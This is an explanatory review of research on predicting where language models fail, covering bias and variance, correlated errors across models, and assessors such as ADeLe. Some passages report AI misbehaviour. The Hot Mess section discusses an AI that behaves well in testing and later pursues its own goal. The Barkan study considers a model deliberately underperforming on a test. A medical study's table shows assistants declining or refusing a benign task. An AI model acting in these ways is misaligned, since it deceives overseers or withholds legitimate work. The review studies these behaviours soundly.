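A large language model's errors are hard to trace because nobody knows exactly what the model has to compute to answer a question. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) avoided this difficulty by training networks with about 40,000 parameters on an artificial game in which the correct prediction is known in every situation.

In each round of the game, the network sees four weights distributed over five slots, and only the total weight in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less makes the round "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything in between makes it "neutral". A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. The network has to give the probabilities that the next round will be low, neutral or high. The right answers are 50%, 25% and 25% if the switch is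 off, and 25%, 25% and 50% if it is on.

The trained networks were almost perfect on average, but they failed on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, such as a high or low round followed by several neutral ones. In the worst cases, their probabilities were about as far off as if they had given the right answers for the other switch position.

Tsiokos then tested a later set of three networks on every possible combination of slot totals and recorded when they misidentified the type of round. Of 473 mistakes, 433 occurred when the first slot's total was within one unit of 12 or 24. These borderline cases make up 3.8% of all combinations. The networks got about 16% of them wrong, compared with 0.06% of the rest. Tsiokos had already singled out the borderline cases in earlier experiments, so this concentration of errors was partly expected. A person who knew the rules of the game but nothing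 about the inside of the networks could have guessed where most of the mistakes would be.

Extra training on borderline cases, the networks' known weak spot, did not reliably help. The mistakes almost vanished when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals as an additional input, with a separate signal for each possible value. When the networks received the same totals as plain numbers, they still made between 10 and 317 mistakes.

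Of 42 constructed sequences on which these networks still did badly, Tsiokos traced 20 to a misread round and 3 to the way the network carried information forward. The other 19 have not yet been explained. The study covers one artificial task, with three networks per setting. Tsiokos writes that it has yet to be tested whether errors in larger systems also cluster at such boundaries.

### Whether skill on one problem predicts skill on similar ones

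In her essay, Mitchell is more pessimistic about prediction. She argues that people who are good at one kind of problem are often good at similar ones, but that this does not hold for today's AI systems. They perform very well until they fail, often unexpectedly, and they can struggle with a question after a rewording that makes no difference to a person.

Several of the results above support her. GPT-OSS-120B preferred the right answer in all six versions of the car-wash question that Li and colleagues scored, but had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models on their wider set of questions with hidden requirements. In BrainBench, two questions with the same kind of trap could have accuracies at opposite ends of the scale. A teacher who saw a pupil solve one of them would reasonably expect the pupil to solve the other, but the same inference is unsafe for a language model.

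The successful predictions relied on a different sort of similarity. McCoy and colleagues inferred GPT-4's weakness from how likely the text of the answer was, rather than from its results on problems that people find similar. A person decoding a cipher by rule would hardly need to consider that likelihood. Li and colleagues could explain the car-wash error by measuring how models respond to distance in a question about coffee. Someone who judged the tasks by how hard they are for people would have missed both patterns.

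Mitchell is therefore right that success at one problem is weak evidence of success at a similar-looking one, but someone who has studied the system can still foresee failures that look bizarre to a user. So far, though, these predictions are mostly about how often models fail. Even on questions that require an object to be present, the 14 models Li and colleagues tested were right more often than not, so predicting that a model would fail a given question would usually have been wrong.

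### How long the errors last

Once an error is well known, developers may correct it, and later models may be trained on text about it. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes a retest in consumer chat apps on 3 May 2026, about three months after the question had spread. The retest used slightly different wording and a distance of 100 feet (about 30 metres). Of 51 answers, 21 were plainly wrong.

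Claude Opus 4.7 was right. With reasoning switched off, the GPT models from 5.2 to 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, only GPT-5.4 failed, as it had in March. DeepSeek's R1 recommended walking in April and, after an update, driving in May. Mistral's default model in March was right in two of three modes, and its successor was right in none. Each setting produced only one answer, and the same model may answer differently from one run to the next, so some of these changes could be chance.

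The question is also becoming less informative. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the car in only four of Wunderlich's ten runs, sometimes because of its argument about calories. In a later poll by Opper, the company behind Wunderlich's test, it chose the car, gave the correct reason, and cited a description of the car-wash test. An answer like this shows that the system had found a description of the test, so new questions are needed to check whether it makes the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

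Progress on such questions has been slower. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30.3% of SaliTrap's missing-prerequisite traps, compared with 27.2% for Opus 4.6. Across all four kinds of trap, Opus 4.7 scored 54.8%, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. These comparisons probably understate the improvement, because Wu and colleagues chose which questions to keep based on the failures of four models, which included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The newest models compared date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

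## Whether errors repeat across runs and across models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. People can correct an error in advance if it repeats in every run, but they can only average out a random error or catch it when it happens.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100. One model always gives 110, and another gives 90 or 110 equally often. Both are off by 10 every time, so both have a mean squared error of 100. Subtracting 10 from every answer makes the first model exact but doubles the second model's mean squared error, because its answers become 80 and 100. Averaging many answers brings the second model's estimate close to 100 but leaves the first model's at 110.

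Random errors can still occur on predictable kinds of questions. The second model might answer every question exactly except those that involve converting miles to kilometres. Nobody can predict whether its next conversion will be too high or too low, but a user who knows the pattern can ask it those questions several times and trust it on the rest.

### Bias and variance

Let X be the true value, A the answer in a given run, and m the average answer over many runs. The error A − X is the sum of A − m and m − X. Squaring this sum and averaging over runs gives

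E[(A − X)²] = (m − X)² + E[(A − m)²]

because A − m averages zero and the cross term disappears. The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, and the second is the *variance*. The *incoherence* of a system's errors is the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is 0 for the model that always says 110 and 1 for the model that alternates around 100. Most real systems have both kinds of error. A model that says 110 or 130 equally often has an average of 120, a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is 500 and its incoherence is 0.2. Subtracting 20 from each answer reduces the mean squared error to 100, and then averaging ten of the corrected answers reduces it to 10.

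Anyone can estimate the variance by asking the same question repeatedly, but estimating the bias requires knowing the right answer to that question or to similar ones. A constant error is therefore not always foreseeable. If a model is always 10 too high on some questions and 10 too low on others, with no visible pattern, nobody can predict the direction of its error on a new question. The car-wash error was both constant and foreseeable for the 33 models that recommended walking in all ten runs, since anyone who had seen a few runs could have predicted the next answer.

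### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this decomposition to study how AI systems fail. A system whose errors are mostly constant might be pursuing a wrong goal. They call a system a hot mess if its errors are mostly random. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety-related behaviour such as accepting shutdown, and 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench.

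The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt. The advanced models gave a probability for each option. The main measure uses logarithms of these probabilities, but a version based on the Brier score gave similar results and is easier to follow. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

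Errors can be partly predictable even when incoherence is high. Suppose the right option is A, and a model chooses A with full confidence in nine runs out of ten and B in the tenth. Its average answer is 90% A and 10% B, so its squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which leaves 0.18 for the variance and gives an incoherence of 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. A user can't tell which run will go wrong but knows that the wrong answer will be B.

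For the software problems, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each of 30 attempts passed. A test the model fails every time adds only to bias, while one it passes half the time adds equally to bias and variance.

They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. In all the models, errors were more incoherent on the tasks with longer reasoning or more actions. On the science questions, both bias and variance rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster. This doesn't follow from the definition of incoherence, because a hard question can also mislead a model in the same way every time. A commenter on a critical blog post called the finding trivially obvious, on the grounds that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random.

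Hard questions also take longer, so length might matter only as a sign of difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. The difference might then come from the questions and have little to do with how the models reason. This is a fair objection to the claim that longer reasoning causes incoherence, and the experiment can't rule it out. It matters less for prediction, because a user who sees an unusually long chain of reasoning has grounds to expect a different answer next time, whatever the cause.

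### Model size and averaging

Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were not consistently more or less coherent. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size even on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

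Averaging worked as theory predicts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. If E is the number of answers in a group, the expected error is

bias² + variance / E

so the variance shrinks and the bias stays. What remains after averaging is mostly the constant part, which people may be able to foresee. Averaging is only practical when the system can try again from the same starting point. An AI agent that has deleted the wrong file can't take the average of 32 attempts. Telling models to reason for longer also made the errors slightly more coherent in every case except Sonnet 4.

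In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that a network learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably.

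These networks always took their most likely next step, however, so a network that started twice from the same point would end in the same place. The variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points. Someone with a copy of the network could predict each of its errors exactly by running it first. The result may still be evidence about what networks learn first, but it is not evidence about errors that change from run to run.

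### Whether the criticism of the study succeeds

The study drew a lot of criticism, most of it about what the word "incoherence" suggests. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly errs. The measure describes only how a system's errors divide between bias and variance, not how well the system pursues a goal when it succeeds. One of the researchers agreed in a comment that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name.

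RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that incoherence increases robustly with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of those two is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, such as animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. RobertM's description is closer to the data from tests of language models, but Sohl-Dickstein's weaker claim, that more intelligent models don't consistently make more coherent errors, still holds.

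The most serious dispute is about more powerful AI. Hägele and colleagues suggest that its failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained it for. RobertM objects that this assumes there won't be an AI that behaves well during testing and pursues its own goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such an AI's behavior would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. That is true once the AI acts on its goal. But while it behaves well, it makes no errors to decompose, so RobertM is right that tests like these can't show how likely such an AI is.

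Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They can measure bias only where there is a definite right answer, so for open-ended questions they measured only how much the answers varied. Variation in those answers isn't necessarily an error. A good player of rock-paper-scissors varies their moves on purpose, and a novelist may want ten different suggestions. The researchers also didn't investigate why errors become less consistent. They believe that the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that constant errors, which outsiders have the best chance of foreseeing, will come to dominate as models improve if developers train them towards the wrong objective, such as pleasing users instead of informing them.

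The link between reasoning length and incoherence largely holds up despite this. RobertM writes that the study could honestly have reported only that link. The researchers did this work in summer 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Runs that fail completely

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. A small medical study shows how much the kind of failure matters to a user. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 chat assistants to describe 60 exam questions on hormone disorders rather than answer them. Each assistant filled in a table three times with the same instructions, giving eight details about each question, such as its chapter, its difficulty and the knowledge it tests. A table row counted as correct only if all eight details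 were right.

| Assistant | Rows completed | Correct rows in completed runs | Correct rows overall | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | nothing |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% | refused to read the file in one run |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% | the platform cut off one run |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% | declined the task in two runs |
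| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 25.6% | 25.6% | shortened or reworded the knowledge tested |
| Qwen 3.7 | 9.4% | 66.7% | 6.1% | stopped after 5 or 6 rows in every run |

GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both did badly overall, but they call for different responses. When GLM-5.1 returns nothing, the user notices and can try again. If each run independently has a one-in-three chance of failing, three attempts will produce at least one table 96% of the time. GPT-5.5 returned a full table every time, so a hurried user might accept it. But its errors were mostly in the same column, and someone who knew this could check that column or change the instructions. Qwen 3.7 was the most predictable model, and running it again would not have helped.

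Zhang and colleagues write that a test with a single run would have ranked GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the best, but two of Gemini's three runs would have put it last. Three runs are too few to establish that an assistant is reliable, since one that fails half the time still has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three. Some failures came from the platform rather than the model, because the researchers used ordinary chat websites. Kimi K2.6, for example, hit a limit on how often it could use its tools.

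Several assistants in this study also made some of the same errors. On one exam question, four assistants replaced the examiner's rating of how well students should know the material with their own.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Averaging repeated runs can't remove a model's bias, but averaging different models might, if their biases point in different directions. Suppose that n models have errors with variance σ² and that the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The error variance of their average is

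σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each model's error has a variance of 100 and the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the variance to 10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published results from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

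Shared companies and architectures explain some of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, the researchers' regression gives an agreement of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

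The comparison with chance makes these figures look somewhat more striking than they are. Exam writers include wrong options meant to tempt people, so students who don't know the answer would also tend to choose the same ones. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and the leaderboard would mark them all wrong. This could explain part of the rise with accuracy. Shared errors caused by tempting options are no less predictable, because if one model chooses a wrong option, an observer has reason to expect the same choice from another model that gets the question wrong.

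Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent, c_exp:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means complete agreement. Take two models that are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so c_exp is 0.653. If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.)

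CAPA therefore also reflects whether models fail on the same questions, and it can be high for that reason alone. If the two models in the example failed on exactly the same questions but chose their wrong options at random, CAPA would be 0.62. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their figure is a better guide to which wrong answer to expect.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models that were further trained to follow instructions. Changing the architecture may not prevent shared errors, much as a new type of network did not protect a Go program from the ring attack. Neither study establishes why the errors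 are shared, although overlapping training data is a plausible reason. Shared errors may also help explain why the averaged forecasts of several language models were still much less accurate than market prices, and they matter when one AI system checks another's work.

Models can also make similar judgments on tasks that have no answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement may not all be error.

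Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) report in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* that newer models also make identical mistakes. They gave 100 questions, each in English and in Turkish, to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Half of the questions were new and unpublished. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and two questions accounted for ten of those errors. On each of the five questions with more than one error, the wrong answers were all the same option. The errors clustered in calculations that update a probability in several steps and in facts that have changed over time. A geneticist who knows which facts have changed might expect models to give the outdated answer.

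There were so few errors that the pattern could look different on another set of questions, and some of the matching wrong answers may come from one model making the same mistake in both languages. But in 13 of the 18 cases where one of the five models missed a question in at least one language, the same model got it right in the other. Each model answered only once per language, so the difference may be due to the translation or to chance. For the few questions that several models missed, seeing one wrong answer would have been enough to predict which option the next model to fail would choose, but not which model that would be or in which language it would fail.

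## Predicting which answers will be wrong

In the genetics benchmark, one model's wrong answer showed which option another model would choose if it also failed, but not which model would fail. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. People who have seen the model at work, the model itself, or an *assessor* could estimate this. An assessor is a separate statistical model that learns from records of an AI system's successes and failures.

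### Measuring how well errors can be located

Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly. A predictor that gives every answer an 85% chance of being right is correct on average but doesn't distinguish the 15 errors from the correct answers. Another predictor gives every correct answer a 99% chance and every wrong one a 95% chance. Its estimates for the wrong answers are far too high, but sorting the answers by these probabilities puts all 15 errors at the bottom of the list.

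The usual measure of this ability to sort is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the example, the first predictor scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

In an intermediate case, two wrong answers have estimated risks of 40% and 20%, and three right answers have estimated risks of 30%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher estimated risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

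AUROC depends only on the order of the risk estimates. Halving all of a predictor's estimates leaves its AUROC unchanged, even though each answer is now rated half as likely to be wrong. A full description of a predictor therefore also has to include how well calibrated it is.

### What people infer from the answers they have seen

Most users guess what a model can do from a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects including law, mathematics and logic.

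For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. On 492 held-out pairs, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. This means people generalize in fairly regular ways. They are also more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% according to BERT's predictions.

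These habits often fail with language models. Participants who saw that an unnamed model had correctly tracked the positions of three players in a football match became more confident that it could answer a similar question about the same players in slightly different roles. When the researchers put both questions to Meta's Llama-2, it got the first right and the second wrong. In another such pair, Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

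A better model can make such mistakes more harmful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but sees the second solve a hard problem and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives 200 right and 100 wrong. Although the second model is at least as good on every question, the first is more useful if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the two models are equally useful.

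To see whether real models show this pattern, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If b is a person's estimate that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for a question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

α is how many times more a wrong answer counts than a right one. A user who relies on a model only when at least 90% confident in its answer has an α of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The final score is the total divided by its highest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1.

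| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. The table supports this only weakly. The differences in the last column are very small and come from samples of 500 question pairs, so they could partly be due to chance. Almost all the weight in that column is on questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean that people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, whether it was GPT-4 or Alpaca. A user who needs to be 99% confident in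 an answer wouldn't rely on either. The study also used BERT to estimate what people believe, because the participants had not judged these particular models.

The table shows that people were bad at locating errors after seeing a single answer. The models are now several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues thought people's expectations would change as they learned more about AI. But other research points to the same cause. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that questions hard for humans are also hard for a language model. Anyone who assumes this will miss errors such as the car-wash answer.

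### Models' estimates of their own success

A model might be able to predict its own failures better than its users can. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by asking models to estimate their probability of success before attempting a task.

In the first of three experiments, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks, then tried to solve them in a separate run. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task in their hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't (an AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success.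 The exception was the Claude family, where each stronger model was less overconfident than the last, but most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

A user who knows a model's record can correct this overconfidence. If the model gives itself an 80% chance of success on average but succeeds 50% of the time, its estimates are predictably too high, and the user can lower them. The model therefore isn't epistemically efficient about its own abilities relative to that user. But lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help the user tell which tasks the model will fail.

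In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, and the model could see all its earlier contracts and their outcomes. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it solved a programming task and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that always knew whether it would succeed would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers repeated this with 512 sequences of contracts.

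GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half from the fifth contract on. Its profits rose, as did those of other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. The gains came mostly from caution, because these models had become only slightly better, if at all, at telling which tasks they could solve. Suppose a model solves 65% of the tasks in the half it is more confident about. If it accepts only that half, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15 dollars per contract offered, without having learned anything new about individual tasks.

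Even the models that became more selective predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, although their actual record was worse. Given those estimates, their decisions were roughly what a rational and somewhat cautious agent would choose, so the bad decisions came mainly from the estimates.

The third experiment used 499 real, multi-step software problems. After each step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models worked on a problem, but only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling their successes from their failures. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident along the way. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment,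 became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than those that didn't.

A Sonnet model's growing confidence late in a task was thus poor evidence that the task was going well. But several Sonnet models gave much more informative estimates when the researchers asked them to look back on the answer they had submitted.

Overconfidence could also expose an AI that tries to hide its abilities. Barkan and colleagues consider a model that deliberately aims for a lower score on a test. To score 50% on a 100-question test, it has to pick 50 questions that it can answer and fail the rest on purpose. If it can really answer only 40 of those 50, it will score 40%. The researchers think current models would miss their target by enough for testers to notice, but testers would need some idea of what the target was.

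Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these tasks. They cite work by Cash and others on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, where language models were about as good as people, or better, at judging which of their own answers were right. Overconfidence is therefore not unique to AI. The study also relies on the probabilities that models state, though these did predict which contracts the models accepted. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and the researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly.

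### How ADeLe predicts success

An assessor doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment. The most thoroughly tested assessor is part of the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

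The method describes questions and models on the same scales:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each question and rates how much it demands of 18 things, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (very much). Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people think. Five are fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about which A's are B's and which B's are C's might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for understanding other people.
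2. The AI system under study answers 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each of the 18 demands, the researchers plot how often the system succeeds at each level. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that the failures mostly reflect the demand in question. The level at which the system succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities together make up its *ability profile*.
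4. GPT-4o rates a new question in the same way, and the researchers compare its demands with the system's abilities.

With only four scales, a system might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system exceeds the demands on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, so Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and give that shortfall as the reason. Knowing the reason is more useful than having a risk estimate alone, because a user can look for other questions with the same demand.

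The ratings don't depend heavily on using GPT-4o as the rater. Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a common set of ratings, and GPT-4o's average agreement with that set was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

### From a profile to a probability

Turning 18 comparisons into one probability requires a rule for combining them. In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues try a simple formula. For an ability a and a demand d, the chance of meeting that one demand is

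σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

which is 50% when ability and demand are equal. In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their plain average is 67%, which hides the shortfall. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, gives more weight to low values and comes to 52%. Even this is a mild warning for a system that has only a 12% chance of meeting one of the demands, and with 18 scales a single weakness would count for less still.

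The full formula, which also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess, reached an average AUROC of 0.76 in its best version. Anyone with the profile and the ratings could apply it with a pocket calculator.

The main assessor is a *random forest*, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. Its inputs are the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. From a particular system's results on past questions, it learns which combinations of these inputs the system tends to fail. It needs no ability profile, because those results already reflect the system's strengths and weaknesses. Training it for one system took four seconds on a laptop processor.

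### How well the predictions hold up on new material

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessor on familiar material, new tasks and new benchmarks. For familiar material, its training included other questions from the same tasks. For the other two conditions, they withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. They compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question: a Llama model with extra training for this purpose, and a random forest that uses numerical summaries of the words. The table shows AUROCs from the 2025 preprint, averaged over 15 language models with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

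| Assessor | Familiar material | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Demand ratings, predicting GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, predicting o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Llama model, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries, average | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar material, a trained language model did as well as the demand ratings. The ratings did better on new material, and on new benchmarks the word summaries were no better than guessing. The supplement to the published version gives nearly the same average for familiar material, 0.838. It also reports results of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the rater.

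The assessor was also well calibrated. Its predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by about 1 percentage point on familiar material and 4 points on new benchmarks. It was much better calibrated than the models in Barkan and colleagues' study, which predicted their own success. The two studies' AUROCs can't show which kind of predictor locates errors better, because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

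*ADeLe*, an announcement by Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, describes the method as predicting performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This number is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which in the preprint applies to familiar material, rather than the share of predictions that were correct. That share would be a poor measure in any case. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so somebody who always predicted success would be right 84.3% of the time without identifying any errors.

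The assessor's predictions got worse when it moved from familiar material to new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length. Its AUROC dropped by 0.14 for o1 but by only 0.06 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 20 benchmarks contain too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models reach their limits. They also think the assessor was trained on too few combinations of demands, and they expect more varied questions to help, which is plausible but untested. For now, the assessor is least reliable at predicting a strong model's errors on unfamiliar material.

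Some of the assessor's success comes from superficial features. With only three inputs (how unusual a question is, how much work it involves and how easy it is to guess), it still reached 0.74 on familiar material and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones, for example, but knowing this is little evidence of what a model can do. Without those three inputs, the assessor reached 0.83 and 0.73, almost as well as with all 19, so the other 16 ratings also carry much of the information. The full set of ratings predicted o1's errors on familiar material much better than a single 1-to-5 rating of each question's difficulty by GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.71.

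These results suggest that some failures only look jagged. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second test demands much more. The gap will surprise only users who rely on the label "reasoning" instead of rating how much the questions demand.

The car-wash question, however, is short and needs only everyday knowledge, so GPT-4o would presumably rate its demands as low, and the assessor would then probably predict a correct answer. The ratings also can't easily capture small changes in wording that reverse a model's answer, since two very similar versions of a question would typically get the same ratings, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Randomness in the model's answers, lucky guesses and memorized questions also limit how well any assessor of this kind can predict errors.

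### What the predictions are worth to a checker

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong, and a checker has time to examine 200. This error rate is close to o1's on the ADeLe questions. To see what a given AUROC is worth, assume that the assessor's risk scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for right answers and on d for wrong ones. The AUROC is then

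AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to d = 1.41. The checker examines every answer with a score above a cutoff t, chosen so that

0.15 × Φ(d − t) + 0.85 × Φ(−t) = 0.20

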